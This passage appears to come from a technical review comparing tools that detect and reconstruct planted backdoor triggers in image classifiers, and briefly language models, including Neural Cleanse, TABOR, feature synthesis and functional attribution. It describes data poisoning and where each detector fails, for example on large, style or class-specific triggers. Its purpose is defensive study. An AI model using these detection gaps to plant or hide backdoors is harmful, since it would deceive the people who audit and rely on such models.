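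SentiNet got these results even though Grad-CAM was consistently poor at outlining small patches in the trigger tests, because SentiNet doesn't need an exact outline. Its final decision depends on the labels of other photographs, and a region that contains the trigger and some of its surroundings can still change those labels.

The defence assumes that the trigger is small, forms a connected region and works on almost any photograph. It would probably miss the green star that makes the network mislabel only wallets as "orangutan", because few of the 100 clean photographs would show a wallet. Chou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, and found that altering a sticker to shrink its Grad-CAM region made it less able to fool the network. But someone who controls a model's training can make the model produce misleading maps.

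*Februus* (2019) describes a defence that inpaints the region Grad-CAM marks. The paper reports that this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 100 per cent to almost zero on four datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean photographs.

Removing a trigger works only if what remains of it can't activate the backdoor. In the test by Lin and colleagues, a small piece left over from one trigger still produced the wrong label, and repairs based on Grad-CAM restored the correct label only 64 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that Februus's near-zero attack success rate may not hold for other triggers. It doesn't directly contradict that rate, because the triggers differed and an attack can fail without the network giving the correct label.

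When Grad-CAM finds only half of the trigger, SentiNet and Februus fail in opposite cases. If either half can activate the backdoor, SentiNet can still detect the attack by pasting the half that was found, but Februus removes only that half and leaves the other working. If the backdoor needs the whole trigger, Februus disables it by removing half, but SentiNet misses the attack because the half it pastes has no effect.

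### A new path and a different way to remove patches

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, argue that integrated gradients and similar path methods struggle with backdoors. They blame saturation, dependence on the reference input, and a failure to show how the trigger interacts with the rest of the picture. Their replacement adds noise and a second copy of the reference r to the path. At step α, it computes the gradient at

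p = r + α( r + α(x − r + g) ), where g = x + εx

and ε is random noise. As in integrated gradients, it then multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − rᵢ.

Because of this last step, the method still assigns no attribution to a trigger pixel that matches the reference. The second copy of a black reference is all zeros, so it also adds nothing.

The evidence on triggers is mixed and mostly visual. Kumari and colleagues planted small patterns, such as crosses and stars, that filled 0.45 or 0.9 per cent of the photograph. In their sample maps, ordinary integrated gradients marked a single trigger. When there were two, it marked the cross but had trouble with the star, while Xplain marked both. They also planted a decoy pattern that changed the label only 0.02 per cent of the time, and report that the older methods gave it too much importance.

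Xplain scored best in all the researchers' numerical comparisons with four other path methods, but the comparisons used ordinary photographs and did not measure overlap with a trigger. The researchers also criticise the older methods for concentrating on the trigger and neglecting the pixels around it. An engineer who wants to locate the trigger might prefer the older methods' narrower maps.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for naturally occurring shortcuts instead. Their method leaves out one of a vision transformer's 196 patches, or tokens, at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. It then compares the largest fall outside the box around the object with the largest fall inside it:

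M-TSI = max(fall outside the box) / max(fall inside the box)

A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box, which may indicate a shortcut.

The researchers applied this method to three networks with the same design but different training. The average ratio was between 0.35 and 0.68 for ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, and between 0.83 and 0.94 for photographs that at least one misclassified. Some high ratios came from watermarks. In a separate test on mammograms, some maps marked tissue outside the breast.

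Many other high ratios had more harmless explanations. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box contained only a few of the plants. In the standard network, the class "space bar" had the highest average ratio among correctly classified photographs, at 4.99, but the keyboard around a space bar is reasonable evidence for the label. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the scores against known spurious correlations. For now, the ratio is better suited to choosing photographs for a person to inspect than to deciding whether a network has a bug. It may also miss a watermark that covers several patches if the network can recognise the watermark with any one patch missing.

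### What the successful cases share

The table compares the main cases by four things that might explain their success:

| Case | Compact feature | Comparison of many maps | Expert knowledge | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Removed the tag and added it to a car |
| Aeroplane padding | No, strips along the edges | Needed | Not needed | Changed the padding |
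| COVID-19 detectors | Markers yes, patient position no | Helped to show recurring marks | Needed for some features | Swapped markers and moved shoulders |
| Wolves and snow | No, background | Students saw ten examples | Not needed | None, because the researchers had built in the bug |
| SentiNet | Yes, by assumption | Not needed | Not needed | Pasted the region onto clean photographs |

A compact feature helps but isn't essential, as the snow and padding cases show. The feature does need a location that a viewer can recognise. Comparing many maps was decisive only for the padding, which affected some of the aeroplane photographs and was easy to miss in any single one. Expert knowledge mattered most for the radiographs, because a layperson may not know whether the diaphragm is relevant to COVID-19, whereas anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse.

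In every case where the bug was not already known, researchers followed up the map with an intervention. The interventions make the findings credible, but they don't explain why the maps succeeded, because an intervention can only test a suspicion that someone already has. The published cases also can't show how often maps succeed, because nobody has counted the searches that found nothing or led to a false suspicion.

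In all these cases, the misleading feature was already in the pictures people examined. Natural shortcuts are often common in ordinary data, like the tag on a fifth of the horse photographs, but a planted trigger can be very rare in the training data, and an attacker can keep it out of the test data altogether. SentiNet and Februus avoid this problem by waiting until a photograph with the trigger arrives, but an engineer who checks a network before release may have no such photograph.

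## Do other tools find planted bugs better?

An attribution map scores only what is in the input, so it can't reveal the yellow square to someone who has no photograph containing it. Other tools don't need such a photograph, and some have recovered triggers that their users had never seen, but most have failed on triggers that cover the whole image. Researchers have tested these tools differently from attribution maps, so it is hard to say which find bugs better.

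### Building an input that contains the trigger

Poisoned training stores the link between yellow squares and "tench" in the network's weights, and the link is there whether or not a test photograph contains a yellow square. Feature synthesis makes use of this. A program starts with a patch of random noise, Δ, pastes it into ordinary photographs x, and changes the patch step by step to raise the probability of "tench":

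maximise over Δ: average over x and t of log p_tench(x with t(Δ) pasted in)

Here t is a random change, such as a shift in position or size, so that the patch has to work in more than one exact arrangement. The program uses the same kind of derivative as the input gradient, but uses it to update the patch over many steps instead of displaying it once. If yellow raises the probability of "tench", the patch can turn yellow even though none of the photographs contained yellow.

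The patch may also turn into something else, because a picture of a real tench raises the probability too, as do many patterns that people can't interpret. Synthesis methods therefore differ mainly in how they restrict the search.

### Nine methods and 1,000 people

In the second half of their study, Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on all twelve of their backdoors. Seven came from earlier work and two were new:

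| Method | How it makes its pictures | How much it helped people |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a compact mask and pattern that produce the target class | Among the least |
| Feature visualisation from wave patterns (two versions) | Builds an image that strongly activates the target class's logit, or inner neurons linked to it | Among the least |
| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network (two versions) | Has the same two goals | Logit version among the most, inner-neuron version less |
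| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch directly | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversary | Adjusts the inner activity of an image generator until its output works as a patch | Among the most |
| The same with a retrained generator (new) | Retrains the generator to produce many such patches | Among the most |
| SNAFUE (new) | Makes synthetic patches, then looks for natural pictures that activate the network in a similar way | Among the most |

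For each backdoor, a method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that came closest to the method's goal. They showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100, and a tenth group saw pictures from all nine, for a total of 1,000 people. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

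No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time. If a share k of the participants recognised the trigger and the rest guessed at random, the expected score would be

k + (1 − k)/8

so a score of 50 per cent would mean that about 43 per cent recognised it. The combination of all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

None of the methods helped people find the style triggers, such as elephant skin. Some correct answers about these triggers may have been accidental. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right texture than the wrong ones.

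SNAFUE can only return pictures from its pool of 265,457, so it brings back some of the dependence on data that synthesis was meant to avoid. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the pool in a separate run, the search returned the right trigger in its top ten for only two of the four backdoors. But people can describe natural pictures more easily than synthetic ones, and the method includes an intervention, pasting each candidate into other photographs to check that the label changes.

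SNAFUE also found weaknesses that nobody had planted in another ImageNet network. For example, pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network answer "carton". SNAFUE did much worse when the classes were unrelated. Of 1,000 natural pictures meant to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half of the photographs. Many planted backdoors also connect unrelated things, such as forks and cicadas, but in those cases the poisoning has created a link that the search can find.

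### Does synthesis do "more with less"?

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools do "more with less" than attribution tools on the same task. The synthesis methods did have less to work with in one respect, since only the attribution methods received photographs with the trigger. But the synthesis methods received the target class and, for backdoors that work on only one kind of object, the source class as well. An engineer who suspects a backdoor in an ImageNet network would not know the target class and would have to search up to 1,000 classes.

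The claim that synthesis works better than attribution is harder to justify, because the two were tested on different tasks. The researchers scored attribution maps by their pixel-by-pixel correlation with the trigger mask, and synthesis by how often people picked the right answer from a list. A correlation of 0.3 can't be compared with 40 per cent correct answers. The list also made the synthesis task easier, because a vague yellow blob may be enough to choose a smiley over seven alternatives but not enough to think of a smiley unprompted.

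Giving both tools the same questionnaire would not make the comparison fair either. If the photograph contained the trigger, most people would probably spot the smiley without an attribution map, and if it didn't, the map wouldn't help them find it. The results therefore support the narrower claim that synthesis can sometimes discover a trigger where attribution can't.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then opened the benchmark to other teams. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges on the same ResNet-50. One was to beat the previous best score of 49 per cent on the twelve known backdoors. A team from UNIST in South Korea set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the retrained generator.

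The other challenge was to name the triggers of four more backdoors, which brought the total to 16. Only the triggers were secret, so entrants apparently knew the target classes. All four triggers were ordinary objects, and they worked just 18 to 40 per cent of the time. Five entries made guesses:

| Entry | Spoon (causes "lawn mower") | Carrot (causes "drum") | Chair (causes "coho salmon") | Potted plant (causes "punching bag") | Correct |
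|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

This is stronger evidence than the questionnaire, because the entrants had no list of options and were very unlikely to guess "carrot" by chance. However, the entrants were specialists, while the questionnaire tested members of the public.

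Several of the wrong answers resemble the target class or are associated with it, such as a barrel, which looks like a drum, and boxing gloves, which go with a punching bag. Prototype generation, which builds images that activate the target class, had the same difficulty. When it only maximised the logit, strong natural features of the class tended to hide subtler ones such as triggers. FEUD, which combines a synthetic patch with a text description and an image generator, reduces the problem by penalising patches that resemble the target class.

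Both entries with four correct answers also compared the backdoored network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction v in an inner layer of the network and measures

sensitivity = v · ∂f_target/∂h

where h is the layer's activity. A word is suspicious if the backdoored network is much more sensitive to it than the ordinary network is. This is a relative of attribution that scores words instead of pixels, so no photograph has to contain a carrot, but the word has to be on the list of candidates. The comparison also requires a clean network trained on the same classes. That is easy to get for ImageNet, but probably not for a company's private classifier.

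Across the study and the competition, Casper and colleagues found that several methods could help people rediscover all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find. They suggest that current methods may be too weak to reveal these triggers, or that members of the public can't recognise them from pictures.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Security researchers have a more specialised form of synthesis, which tries to recover the trigger and also decides whether the network has a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning every photograph into a "tench" should take a much smaller change than turning every photograph into a "harvester". For each class y, their program looks for the smallest mask m and a pattern Δ that do this to a set of clean photographs:

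minimise over m and Δ: L( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y ) + λ Σ |mᵢ|

The first term is small if the stamped photographs get the label y, and the second penalises large masks. The program then compares the mask sizes s_y of all the classes:

anomaly index = |s_y − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The program flags a class as a target if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose five classes have mask sizes of 15, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, the median distance from it is 10, and the smallest mask has an index of 85/14.8 = 5.7. If a larger trigger increased that mask's size to 85, the index would be only 1.0 and the program would miss the backdoor.

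The program needs the network and correctly labelled clean photographs, but no example of the trigger. In the main test, it detected all six backdoored networks, each with an index above 3, and did not flag the clean versions. However, it wrongly flagged 23 extra classes in one face-recognition network and one extra class in another.

The recovered triggers did not always match the originals. When the original was a simple square, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place, though sometimes with pixels missing. In two networks with triggers designed to activate particular neurons, the recovered triggers appeared in a different place and were less than a sixth of the original size. A recovered trigger like this shows that the network has a shortcut, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what to look for in real photographs.

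Large triggers cause the failure in the example above. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 × 14, or 19 per cent of the image. The limit was 18 per cent for handwritten digits and 39 per cent for a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. Having more classes makes larger triggers detectable because the masks of the uninfected classes are then larger. It also lengthens the search, which took 5.2 hours in full for the face network. Backdoors that work on only one source class require a search over pairs of classes, which takes even longer.

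Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, report that Neural Cleanse often failed even on smaller squares, and raised a false alarm on a clean traffic-sign network. Their own method adds penalties for scattered or oversized masks. It also borrows an idea from attribution, that the trigger alone, without the rest of the photograph, should produce the target class. They scored the recovered mask by its precision (the share of it that belongs to the real trigger), its recall (the share of the real trigger that it covers) and the F1 score, which combines the two:

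F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TABOR averaged an F1 of 0.77 and Neural Cleanse averaged 0.52 on ten white squares of different sizes in two corners of traffic-sign images. Wang and colleagues had detected similar squares without trouble, so the settings or the networks probably affect the results a lot.

TABOR's F1 of 0.77 equals an overlap of 0.63, while the best attribution method in the test by Lin and colleagues averaged 0.52 on photographs that contained the trigger. But TABOR was tested on much easier triggers, plain squares in fixed corners of tiny images, so its higher score doesn't show that it works better.

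Guo and colleagues limit their claims for TABOR to simple shapes in corners, and it did poorly outside that range. Casper and colleagues reproduced its results on small triggers and then tuned it for ImageNet, but it was still among the worst methods they tested. Trigger size can't be the only reason, because the patches they used were fairly small. Those patches were also more detailed and varied than plain squares in a corner.

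Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing reconstruction methods assume a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. A style trigger redraws a photograph in a new texture, which changes different pixels in every photograph, so no single m and Δ can describe it.

### Attribution to internal neurons

Attribution can also help to detect a backdoor from clean photographs if it scores neurons instead of pixels. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, use three steps:

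1. For each class, the program asks which neurons in the second-to-last layer contribute to that class on clean photographs of other things. It averages the scores over the photographs and ranks the neurons.
2. It switches the neurons on strongly, in order of rank, and records how fast the network's accuracy falls. In a backdoored network, a few neurons should be enough to activate the trigger's effect.
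3. A second network reads the resulting curves and decides whether there is a backdoor.

The method relies on the trigger's neurons also responding to ordinary content. Researchers using sparse autoencoders found some backdoor features that were almost inactive without the trigger, and those would be hard to detect with this method.

The data requirements are larger than they seem. The user needs the network's weights and a few labelled clean photographs, but the second network also has to learn from hundreds of other networks, each known to be clean or backdoored. Sikka and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of each collection. The areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, were:

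| Collection of networks | Neuron attribution, best version | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI traffic signs, round 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI traffic signs, round 2 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI traffic signs, round 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Neuron attribution clearly beat Cassandra, a rival method that tests how the network responds to adversarial changes, only in round 2. Neural Cleanse performed at chance in round 1, where each network had five classes. Sikka and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse's search for an unusually small mask works better with more classes.

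In round 2, neuron attribution scored 0.83 for polygon triggers but 0.65 for colour filters, which affect the whole image. It scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class and 0.55, barely above chance, when it worked on only one. It would therefore probably miss a backdoor like the green star that makes a network label wallets, but no other class, as orangutans. Even when it correctly flags a network, it doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

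### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute a prediction to trusted examples instead of pixels or neurons. Their program makes many slightly altered copies of the network's weights and records how the loss on each example changes from copy to copy. If two photographs of aeroplanes both depend on the network's ability to recognise wings, their losses should rise and fall together. A photograph that gets the label "aeroplane" because of a trigger depends on different weights, so its loss should follow a different course. The basic score of an input x is

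score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w) )

where w runs over the altered weights and ŷ is the label that the network gave x. A low score is a warning.

The researchers tested 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. Their measure rewards a defence for reducing the backdoor's success rate and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean inputs:

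effectiveness = ( fall in success rate − fall in accuracy + 1 ) / 2

Functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a rival called STRIP and 0.77 for Neural Cleanse. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The comparison somewhat favours functional attribution, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result for each detector of suspicious inputs, including their own. A real user would have to set the threshold without knowing which inputs contain a trigger.

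On language models, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One backdoor responded to any biography of a software engineer rather than to a particular word. Methods that look for unusual activity inside the network scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on that backdoor.

Average effectiveness fell sharply, to 0.63, when 0.1 per cent of the training images were poisoned. The best rival scored 0.59. Casper and colleagues poisoned only 0.03 per cent of the images for each patch, and those backdoors still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

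The method needs examples on which the network is known to behave normally. When 5 per cent of them secretly contained the trigger, one version's area under the curve fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Processing each text took about 12 seconds on a model with 2 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as long as with rival methods. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using their method to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

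Like an attribution map, functional attribution can't discover a trigger before a triggered input arrives. It also doesn't show which part of the input is responsible.

### Comparisons on the same bugs

Keenan and colleagues' tests included Neural Cleanse but no pixel attribution maps. Denain and Steinhardt compared attribution with caricatures, a kind of synthesis, on the same networks. Caricatures did better on backdoors, but integrated gradients did better on printed class numbers. In Bacha and George's 2025 comparison, a tool that traces predictions to training images did better, but it is useful only to someone who has those images.

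The choice of tool therefore depends largely on what the user has:

| Tool | Data required | Task | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attribution map | Network and an input with the trigger | Locate the trigger | Occlusion consistently beat an edge detector in the 16-method test |
| Feature synthesis | Network, ordinary photographs and a suspected target class | Discover the trigger | 49 per cent correct with eight options, before the 2024 record |
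| RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs | Backdoored network, target class and a clean network for comparison | Discover the trigger | Four of four secret triggers |
| Neural Cleanse | Network and labelled clean photographs | Notice the backdoor and reconstruct the trigger | Six of six backdoored networks, no clean network flagged |
| TABOR | Network and clean photographs | Notice the backdoor and reconstruct the trigger | F1 of 0.97 for an 8 × 8 square on traffic signs |
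| Neuron attribution | Weights, labelled clean photographs and hundreds of networks of known status | Notice the backdoor | Area under the curve of 0.96 on digit networks |
| Functional attribution | Weights, trusted examples and the input to check | Flag an input that contains a trigger | Effectiveness of 0.93 on images; area under the curve of 0.98 to 1.00 on text |
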